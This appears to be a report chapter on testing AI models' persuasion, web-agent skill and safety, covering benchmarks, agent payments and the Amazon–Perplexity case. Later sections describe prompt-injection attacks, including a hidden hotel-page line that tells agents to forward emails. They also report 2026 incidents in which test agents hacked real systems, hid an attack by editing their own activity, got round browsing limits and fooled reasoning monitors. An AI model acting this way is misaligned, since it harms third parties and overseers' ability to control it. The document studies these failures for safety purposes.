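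Memory also makes a new kind of flattery possible. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants go along with a user's false recollection when asked about events that aren't in their stored memories. It also tests whether they accept factual errors related to the user's profile and whether they endorse exaggerated versions of the user's values. An agent could lose its user money by wrongly agreeing that it had been told to pay an invoice.

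These tests of models don't show how personalisation affects people. Akbulut and colleagues studied that in a five-day trial in which 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the week went on, but these changes were the same whether it had survey information, memory or neither. There were small signs that memory had other effects. The rate at which people disclosed personal details grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them, and they were slightly more willing to accept its plausible suggestions in a later task. The researchers treated both findings as exploratory.

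In the first session, participants with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. This was true even of the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The researchers had given both personalised chatbots extra instructions on how to personalise, which may be the cause. Anyone who compares a product with memory on and off should check that nothing else changes.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults had short conversations every weekday for four weeks with one of five versions of the same model. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one. Participants at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100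 more engaging, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four. Those versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, by about six points averaged over the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. This access made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, but it made them more likely to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool. Together, the two trials suggest that attachment depends more on how a model behaves and how often people use it than on what it remembers about them.

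Four weeks is short compared with how long people use these products. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. The finding is worrying, but people who were getting lonelier for other reasons might have used the service more. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't take part in the second survey, which could bias the result either way.

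### What people gain from it

Much of an assistant's usefulness comes from personalisation. An assistant that remembers an allergy, a disability or a tight budget saves its user from repeating it, and a tutor that knows which step a pupil keeps getting wrong can go straight to it. In one experiment that Akbulut and colleagues describe, people preferred models trained on users' preferences to models with no personalisation.

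Personalised persuasion can also do good. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, which found that tailoring the materials to the reader made them more effective at changing health behaviour. They also cite a study in which tailored conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. A ban on all personalised influence would also prevent these beneficial uses.

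Some studies have also found benefits from companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students assigned a wellness companion app had better wellbeing than students without it. However, another study found that texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with another person.

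Outcomes can vary widely between people. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman said her companion had helped her to take her medication regularly. A man said his had helped him to manage stress, and he then stopped both his medication and his therapy. He regarded this as a success, and it may have been, but a survey that measured only his satisfaction couldn't show whether stopping was a good decision.

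### What a threshold should measure

A threshold for personalisation should measure how much more a model changes what people believe or do when it has information about them. If *P* is the average change among people who talk to the personalised model, and *U* the average change among people who talk to the same model without the information, the effect is

*E* = *P* − *U*

Both groups need the same model, goal, evidence and length of conversation. A third group should get the same model with somebody else's details. If that version does as well as the correctly personalised one, people are responding to the appearance of personal attention, and protecting their data would make little difference.

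Asking people how they feel about the AI doesn't reliably show whether it changed their decisions. In the share-ranking experiment, people who received tailored arguments said they felt more influenced but rated the AI no more trustworthy or correct, so a survey of trust would have missed the change in their decisions. Surveys can also overstate the effect on behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's conversational style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave to charity.

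Google DeepMind, which has its own threshold for harmful manipulation, already runs a test that could be extended to do most of this. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards a particular policy, investment or health supplement. Others read cards with arguments for one side. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether people would act, for example by giving up part of their bonus to try the supplement.

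Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and results in India often differed from those in the other two countries. When the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies on policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Yet the extra tactics often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Counting manipulative sentences would therefore give a developer a poor estimate of the model's influence.

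The control group in that test read cards, so the results show what a conversation with the model adds to reading. The test didn't measure the effect of giving the model information about the person, and the researchers leave highly personalised manipulation to future work. A later study could measure this effect by adding a group whose model receives a profile of each participant, using the same tasks and measurements.

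How many people such a test needs depends on the size of the effect it has to detect. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16*σ*² / *δ*²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. Suppose that changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting a 5-point effect then takes about 256 people per group, but detecting the 0.43 points in the *Science* study takes about 35,000. A developer can't recruit that many for every model, and probably doesn't need to, unless it is worried about a very small push on a very large number of voters.

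A threshold for fraud can be coarser. In the worked example, one target in twenty pays. If the threshold were twice that rate, or one in ten, the formula gives about 440 people per group. An alert line at a 50% increase would need about 1,500 per group. That is a lot of people for a simulated fraud that lasts weeks, but a developer could run shorter versions first and save the long one for models that reach the alert line.

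Personalisation is the least well measured of the three skills, partly because it is hard to test. A planning test can run overnight without any participants, and a program can check whether an agent filled in a web form. Measuring influence takes hundreds of people who have to share personal information, and ethics rules forbid causing them the serious harm that the threshold is about. Some of the results are also old by the time they are published. The most advanced models in the *Science* study were those of May 2025, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) warned in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their own result might be a lower limit on what later models could do. The flood-barrier experiment used a much newer model and still found no advantage from tailoring, which is some evidence against that worry, but it tested only one kind of tailoring on one invented decision.

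The test should also include a follow-up. A month after the conversations in the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the extra effect of personalisation fades at the same rate, its 0.43 points would shrink to less than 0.2. The later measurement is the relevant one for a campaign that wants votes in a month's time, but the threshold for fraud should use the immediate result, because a fraudster needs the change to last only until the victim has paid.

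## Testing how well a model acts online

In the simulated fraud, an agent that writes persuasive messages still earns nothing unless it can also run accounts and receive a payment. A program can usually check whether the payment went through. It is harder to judge how often an agent must succeed before it matters, and whether shops, banks and courts will let it act.

### From a screenshot to a saved file

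Some agents work from screenshots. After each action, the scaffold sends the model a new screenshot, and the model responds with an action such as a click at a certain point. Other agents receive the page's code, often cut down to a numbered list of buttons, links and text boxes, so that the model can output "click 27". An agent can also skip the page and send a request directly to a service that accepts requests from software. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight-booking agent that calls some services directly and also reads ordinary web pages.

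An agent sees only part of the website it is using. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the site's database is hidden from the agent. An agent that mistakes an error page for a confirmation will therefore report success, so a good test checks what actually changed on the site instead of relying on the agent's report.

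WebArena, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2023, tests models on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and several other sites. One of its 812 tasks is to plan an efficient route around Pittsburgh's art museums for a user, starting from Schenley Park, and write it into a travel project on the code-hosting site. A successful run goes roughly like this.

1. The scaffold opens a browser that is already signed in to the user's account, and gives the model the request and the first page.
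2. The model searches a copy of Wikipedia for the city's art museums.
3. It looks up the museums on a map site and compares the driving distances.
4. It opens the travel project, edits the main text file, types in the museums in order and saves the change.
5. It outputs a stop command, with a message that the job is done.
6. A program opens the saved file and looks for the text that should be there.

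An agent fails if it puts a perfect route in its final message but never saves the file. However, the program checks only what the test's designers specified, so an agent that saved the right file and deleted another one could still pass.

### The main tests and their scores

| Test | What the agent works on | How success is judged |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copies of websites | A program checks the answer or the final state of the site |
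| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop programs and a browser | A program checks files and settings |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long desktop and web jobs | About 27 weighted checkpoints per job |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 live websites | People, or another model, review the run |
| tau-bench | Customer service for a shop and an airline | A program checks the company's database |

The best agents now score close to the maximum on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of a 2024 test. In the original study, students who didn't know the software well completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12%. By June 2026, the trade magazine R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, using figures from the companies' own documents. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and a specialised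 agent at 90.2%. Alibaba reported 86.1% for its Qwen3.8-Max. One percentage point on this test is fewer than four of its 361 tasks, and Steel.dev, a site that ranks agents, warns that differences in set-up can matter as much as the model. The order of the top few agents is therefore weak evidence of which one a person should trust with a computer.

Agents still fall short of a competent employee on longer jobs. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the 108 tasks in the newer test take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and an agent gets up to 500 steps. On 1 September, AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, counting only jobs in which every checkpoint passed. This standard is severe, because if all 27 checkpoints were equally hard and independent, an agent would need to pass each one about 97% of the time to finish 42% of jobs. But it is the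 right one for a job like filing a tax return, where one wrong field can spoil the rest. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports similar results from Anthropic's own tests of business workflows in November, with 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

GPT-4 completed 14% of WebArena tasks in 2023, while people completed 78%. OpenAI's first browser agent reached 58% in January 2025. On a smaller version of the test, Wang and colleagues found that agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, got stuck partway through nearly half of their runs, often repeating actions that made no progress. Having the agent split the job into subgoals raised the success rate of Gemini models by about ten percentage points. Training with rewards for each subgoal raised the success rate of Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, from 6.4% to 43.0%. The Gemma result matters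 for assessing open-weight releases, because a low score on the day of release may understate what the model can do after further training.

Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites, which, unlike copied ones, can change their menus or run out of stock. In its first results, in 2025, OpenAI's agent completed 61% of tasks and most of the others completed about 30%, although several had scored far higher on an easier live test. Results on live sites are harder to check because researchers can't inspect a real shop's database. They have to rely on people or a model to judge the record of the run, and the model judge in that study agreed with people only about 85% of the time.

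### Succeeding every time, or only once

In tau-bench, which the AI company Sierra published in 2024, the agent works for a business. A second model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools that change the company's database. For example, an airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets, so the agent has to refuse a customer who asks for one, however reasonable the customer sounds. At the end, a program checks whether the database contains what it should.

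The test also made a different way of counting popular. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, its chance of succeeding on all of *k* runs is *pᵏ*, the same formula as for a chain of steps. Its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

| Success per run | All eight runs | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 57% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
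| 90% | 43% | over 99.999% |
| 99% | 92% | over 99.999% |

The middle column applies to someone who has an agent pay the same bill every month. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a less than 50% chance of getting through eight months without a mistake. To raise that chance to 90%, it would have to succeed on 98.7% of runs. The user can't safely fix this by retrying, because a second attempt at a payment that seemed to fail may pay the bill twice.

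A wrongdoer who can retry needs only one success, so the last column is the one that matters, and by that measure an agent that fails nine times in ten is useful. Meta's hacking checkpoint counts success this way, with ten attempts per challenge. But if a bank locks an account after three failures, an agent with a 10% success rate gets in only 27% of the time. Limits on attempts therefore do more against a weak agent than against a strong one.

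Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, as METR's repeated attempts at software tasks showed. In the original tau-bench study, GPT-4o completed about 60% of the shop tasks in a single run. If the tasks had all been equally hard, it should have completed under 2% of them eight times in a row. It actually completed a little under 25%, because some tasks were reliably easy for it. Current models do much better, but their scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Steel.dev lists Fable 5's 85% on OSWorld-Verified as a single-attempt score. Based on that figure alone, its chance of completing a task eight times in a row could be anywhere from 27%, if all tasks are equally hard, to 85%, if it always passes the same ones. A developer that runs each task eight times can publish both the single-run and eight-in-a-row figures with little extra work, and should, because the first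 matters to people who run a task once and the second to people who run it repeatedly.

### From Operator to assistants that stay on

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Operator used a browser on OpenAI's servers and handed control back to the user to log in or enter card details. That July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent. According to Yang and colleagues, its tasks included planning a Japanese breakfast and buying the ingredients.

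The AI search company Perplexity put its agent inside Comet, a browser on the user's own computer. If the user is already signed in to Amazon, the agent can shop there straight away. Perplexity said on its blog that the login details never leave the device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). OpenClaw goes further because it can start work on a schedule without a new request. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that also shops for its users.

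These products differ more in how much authority they have, and for how long, than in how well they use websites. With Operator, a person was normally present when a payment was made. An always-on assistant may act while its user is asleep, so the user has to give permission in advance.

### Logins, money and responsibility

An agent needs a login to act in someone's account. A password usually gives access to the whole account. Some services instead issue a limited key, which might let an agent read a calendar but not delete it, and which the user can cancel without changing the password. Amazon accuses Muse of capturing and storing customers' credentials, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Meta says credentials go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. These claims could both be true, because keeping a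 password from the model protects it from one kind of leak, but the company still holds it.

Payment companies have also tried to narrow an agent's spending authority. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that give an agent a limited-use substitute for the card number. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe followed in September with a token that works for one seller up to a set amount. Google's scheme, from the same month, has the user sign a digital record of what they approve. When the user is present, the record lists the exact items and the price. When they're away, it sets conditions, such as a hotel in Leeds for Friday at under $200.

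A signed record makes it much easier to settle whether the user approved a purchase, but it can't show that the agent chose well. For example, a $190 room beside a motorway could meet all the user's conditions for a booking. Those conditions also need to include a total spending limit and an end date, because an agent allowed to make any purchase under $200 could make ten and spend nearly $2,000.

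The user will often be bound by what the agent does. Nearly every US state has adopted a 1999 model law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The law is less settled on who pays when the agent misreads its instructions, and the answer may depend as much on the developer's terms and the shop's returns policy as on any statute.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

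A shop may not want an agent on its site, even if the customer does. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet agent entered customers' accounts against Amazon's terms and without identifying itself as AI. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

Amazon had a strong precedent. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their logins with that company (Jones Day, 2026). On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The appeals court paused that order within days (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on 4 August.

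The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the law punishes a person who does so without permission. The judges held that the agent is a tool and then looked at how it works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the user is the person accessing Amazon. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the other company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook directly.

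Under this ruling, two agents could place the same order for the same customer and have different legal positions because they are designed differently. Cooley warns developers that an agent carries more legal risk if it doesn't go through the user's computer. Operator didn't, because its browser ran on OpenAI's servers. The judges also left room for a different answer if an agent were more autonomous, so the ruling is weaker support for an assistant that shops unprompted.

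Perplexity publicly compared its agent to hired labour, Payments Dive reported, but in court it preferred a comparison with Safari filling in an address, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The court didn't choose between the parties' analogies. But an employee is a person who can access a computer, and a browser isn't, so the ruling will fit agents less well as they become more like employees.

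Amazon reasonably argues that a business which buys from shops for its customers should do so openly and let a shop decline, but its evidence of harm was less convincing. It claimed that the agent might miss the best price. The judges found this claim weak and abstract, and thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome. PPC Land noted that it has its own shopping chatbot and has tested a feature that buys from other companies' websites.

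On 10 September the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon and left its ruling in place. The ruling concerns a temporary ban, so the case itself continues. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, which the August decision had left open.

### What still stops an agent

A court win for an agent's developer doesn't oblige a website to let the agent in. Amazon began blocking Muse the evening before it filed the new complaint, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who had sent Muse shopping that weekend began seeing a pop-up about an unauthorised AI agent. Muse lost access to one of the world's largest shops overnight, although the model's capabilities hadn't changed.

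Shops that ask agents to identify themselves also create an incentive not to comply, because identified agents are easier to turn away. Payment schemes may reduce this incentive by giving shops something in return for accepting these agents, such as proof that a real customer approved the order.

Identity checks stop agents for another reason. A bank sends a code to a customer's phone, or asks for a face scan, to make sure that the person using the password is the customer. An agent using the password looks much like a thief, so a well-behaved agent has to stop and ask its user to complete the check. This limits how long the agent can work alone and ensures that a person is involved when money moves.

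Copied websites usually have none of these obstacles, so a test on them measures how well an agent performs when sites let it in. Suppose an agent completes 86% of jobs on sites that admit it, but a third of sites don't. It will complete about 57% of what its users ask. Both numbers are worth publishing, because the first changes when the developer trains a better model and the second can change whenever a large website updates its rules.

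For the simulated fraud, the developer should run the payment stage twice, first with the identity checks on and then with them off, and judge the agent's ability by the second run. If the agent completes 50% of the frauds without the checks and 5% with them, banks are providing most of the protection. The developer would then be relying on every bank a victim might use, including those with the weakest checks.

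## Testing whether an online agent stays within its instructions

Identity checks apply when an agent logs in or pays, but they don't limit what it does once its user has given it access. An agent with access to someone's accounts can go wrong in three ways. It can obey a user who wants something harmful, obey instructions planted by a stranger in a web page, message or file, or go beyond its task without being asked. Each failure needs its own test, because an agent that does well on one test can do badly on another.

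### Harmful requests from the user

*AgentHarm* (2024) tests whether an agent will carry out 110 openly malicious tasks, in categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task takes several steps and uses simulated tools, so no real emails are sent, for example. The test measures both whether the agent refuses and how much of the task it completes, because a jailbreak that stops a model refusing may also make it worse at the task. Leading models of 2024 often complied without a jailbreak.

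If an agent refuses a share *r* of the jobs and completes an average share *c* of each of the others, its harm score is roughly

(1 − *r*) × *c*

An agent that refuses half the jobs and completes 80% of the work on the rest scores 40%, the same as an agent that never refuses but completes only 40% of the work. The agent that never refuses is more worrying because its score will rise as it becomes more capable. Developers should therefore publish the refusal rate separately from the completion rate on jobs the agent accepts.

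An open request for fraud is also the easiest kind to refuse. But a user can split the job into steps that look harmless, such as collecting names, then drafting a friendly message, then setting up a payment page. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included such cases in a test of 13 agents, and counted an agent as safe only if it recognised the purpose and stopped before doing harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 98.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1.5%. Both were leading models in 2025, so refusing this kind of request seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains its model. A test of the simulated fraud should include both the open request and the split one.

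### Instructions planted by a stranger

Well-written software keeps instructions and data separate. If someone types a command to delete the database into a form's surname field, the program stores it as a surname. A language model, however, receives its developer's rules, its user's request and the web page it has just opened as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than the page's, but a model can still treat a command on the page as if the user had given it.

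Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places text where an agent will read it, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. A hotel's web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling AI assistants to forward the guest's recent emails to a certain address. The agent can't just ignore every instruction it reads, because some tasks require following them. Someone who asks an agent to install a program, for example, wants it to follow the installation guide. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, that includes such helpful instructions, so an agent can't pass by ignoring every instruction it reads.

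*AgentDojo* (2024) is the usual test for prompt injection. It began with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, set in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat services. An agent might have to summarise its user's unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outsider. A program then checks whether the agent sent it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the test also gives the agent the attacker's task as if its own user had requested it. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure to do so under attack doesn't show that it resists attacks.

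In AgentDojo's first results, attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and a separate program for detecting attacks cut that to 8%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each of 20 different emails had an independent 8% chance of working, at least one would work 81% of the time. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report Anthropic published with the model in November 2025, a single attack succeeded about 5% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. The ten-attempt figure is more useful for an agent that reads an inbox anyone can write to.

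Agents also resist some forms of attack much better than others. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was safe in 98.5% of cases where the attacker tried to override its rules directly. When the attacker hid the trigger in the agent's surroundings, such as in a file, it was safe in only 43.1% of cases.

The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent can reach, and OpenClaw can reach its user's messages and browser. In early 2026 the security company Koi found more than 300 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public library, many designed to steal passwords. OpenClaw's developers also fixed a flaw that let an attacker take control once a user opened a malicious link. Neither problem requires a model to mistake data for an instruction, so an agent could have both even if its model scored perfectly on AgentDojo.

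### Going beyond the task

An agent can also do harm when its user means well and nobody is attacking it. In one of the 570 cases that Chen and colleagues wrote, a user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads", paid for with the card "we used last time". The agent finds several saved cards and no list of names. A safe agent would stop to ask the user, but many agents guess and pay.

Across the 13 agents, only 7.4% of runs were safe in cases that depended on a missing detail, a lower rate than for any kind of attack in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall result against hostile users, at 95.8%, but was safe in only 5.9% of the missing-detail cases. GPT-5.1 did best in those cases, at 26.5%.

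The exact percentages deserve some caution. The marking is strict, so an agent that asks about the card but guesses the names still fails. Another model did the marking, although it matched the verdict of two human reviewers on 202 of 210 runs. When Chen and colleagues reran ten of the missing-detail cases in a follow-up experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 60% of them. Every agent did badly in the main test, and that pattern is more convincing than any one number. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may ask more often.

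Developers run their own tests of destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user wanted to keep. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model failed one such test 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. When testers wrote the beginning of Mythos Preview's response, it behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, which could still mean up to 100 cases in every million.

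### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 agents under test took unauthorised actions on real systems at several organisations.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models could do for an attacker. In July it gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and with the developers' hacking filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions, about one in five. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

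In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but the agents had been active over four days. AISI concluded that the agents were pursuing the task they had been set, that errors in some prompts had made the task look impossible, and that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the agents from succeeding.

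Anthropic found four incidents of its own and disclosed three of them on 30 July. An outside partner had built hacking exercises in which the agents were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. A mistake had left the connection open, and the agents got into other people's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

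- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, then stopped when it realised they were real.
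- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abandon the exercise.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about harm. It found no sign that they had aims beyond the exercise. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misconduct this severe, partly because none had combined mixed evidence about whether the setting was real with a task that could not be completed by permitted means.

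Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios treated it as the same kind of problem, in which models reached real systems during safety tests. Anthropic has since rebuilt parts of that attack in simulation to test its own models. OpenAI responded to the incident by reviewing its earlier training and testing, and in mid-August it found another breach.

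According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June. It found a way to run commands on the server behind an Australian Medicare statistics page, and opened non-public files. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that the government had no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four Australian government systems that month. OpenAI notified the government by email to a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

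*OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the aftermath. It described the episode as a new kind of cyber incident and said that developers and governments still have to work out how to notify each other of such incidents.

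Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, which the company disclosed in October. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits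 During Internal Tests* (2026).

All the cases whose setting is known came from testing, training or a developer's internal use, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. The hacking exercises are a particularly poor guide to everyday products, because agents are told to attack something and the usual filters are switched off. The Medicare breach is stronger evidence of a risk to ordinary users, because it began with a request for public statistics that a student or journalist might make.

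### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

AISI followed up its incident with experiments, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the record of the attack just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

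With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the record telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, because the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

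Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some of that reasoning was poor. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although a human programmer using such tools would have the same file.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without details of the training. Whatever the cause, asking an agent what it would do is a much less reliable test than watching it work. A developer that wants to know whether its agent would pay a suspicious invoice should send it such an invoice partway through a long job and see what it does.

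### Safeguards and what they cost

Narrow permissions, such as the limited keys that some services issue, reduce the damage whatever the cause of the failure, even if an attacker takes over the agent completely. A list of permitted websites would have kept AISI's agents away from real programmers, and AISI is now adding finer network controls. However, the user has to predict what a job will need. A travel agent limited to three booking sites will miss a cheaper fare on a fourth, and a user who keeps having to add sites may eventually permit them all.

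**Confirmation before irreversible acts** means that the agent stops before it pays, deletes or sends something. Chen and colleagues tried the simplest version, an instruction to pause for a human when a request was ambiguous or the stakes were high. The gains were small and inconsistent because agents often didn't notice that they were making an assumption. A scaffold that stops every payment above a set amount works better, since it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the user then has to be available, which makes an assistant that works overnight much less useful. Someone who sees 40 requests a day will also probably stop reading them.

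**Separating private data, untrusted content and outgoing messages** protects against data theft by prompt injection, which requires an agent that can see private data, read the attacker's text and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks the theft. An email assistant might read everything but send messages only to people its user has already written to, but then it can't contact a new hotel by itself. A developer can also use two models, one that reads the hotel's page and passes on only a date and a price, and another that holds the card details. Instructions hidden in the page never reach the model with the card. However, useful information that doesn't fit the form, such as a note that the pool is closed, is also lost, and a dishonest hotel can still give a false price.

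**Automatic checks on each action** need less of the user's time. *StepGuard* places a second model between the agent and its tools, and measures both how many attacks succeed and how much useful work is lost. Lost work matters because a checker that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps will, if its errors are independent, interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-step jobs. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic adopted a check of this kind for its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

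Checks that rely on the agent's written reasoning are weaker than checks on its actions. When Anthropic tested reasoning-based monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A monitor that looked only at the actions would have been less prone to this error.

### Whether greater ability makes agents safer

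Chen and colleagues found that models that followed instructions better were generally safer too, but the relationship was uneven across successive models.

| Model | Safe runs, well-meaning users | Safe runs, hostile users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.4% | 66.1% |
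| GPT-5 | 38.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.3% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 95.8% |

The larger Llama model is considerably more capable than the smaller one but hardly any safer. GPT-5.1 was a modest update to GPT-5, yet its safe rate against hostile users was more than double GPT-5's. This suggests that safety training accounts for much of the improvement, and that a model's ability matters mainly because the training builds on it.

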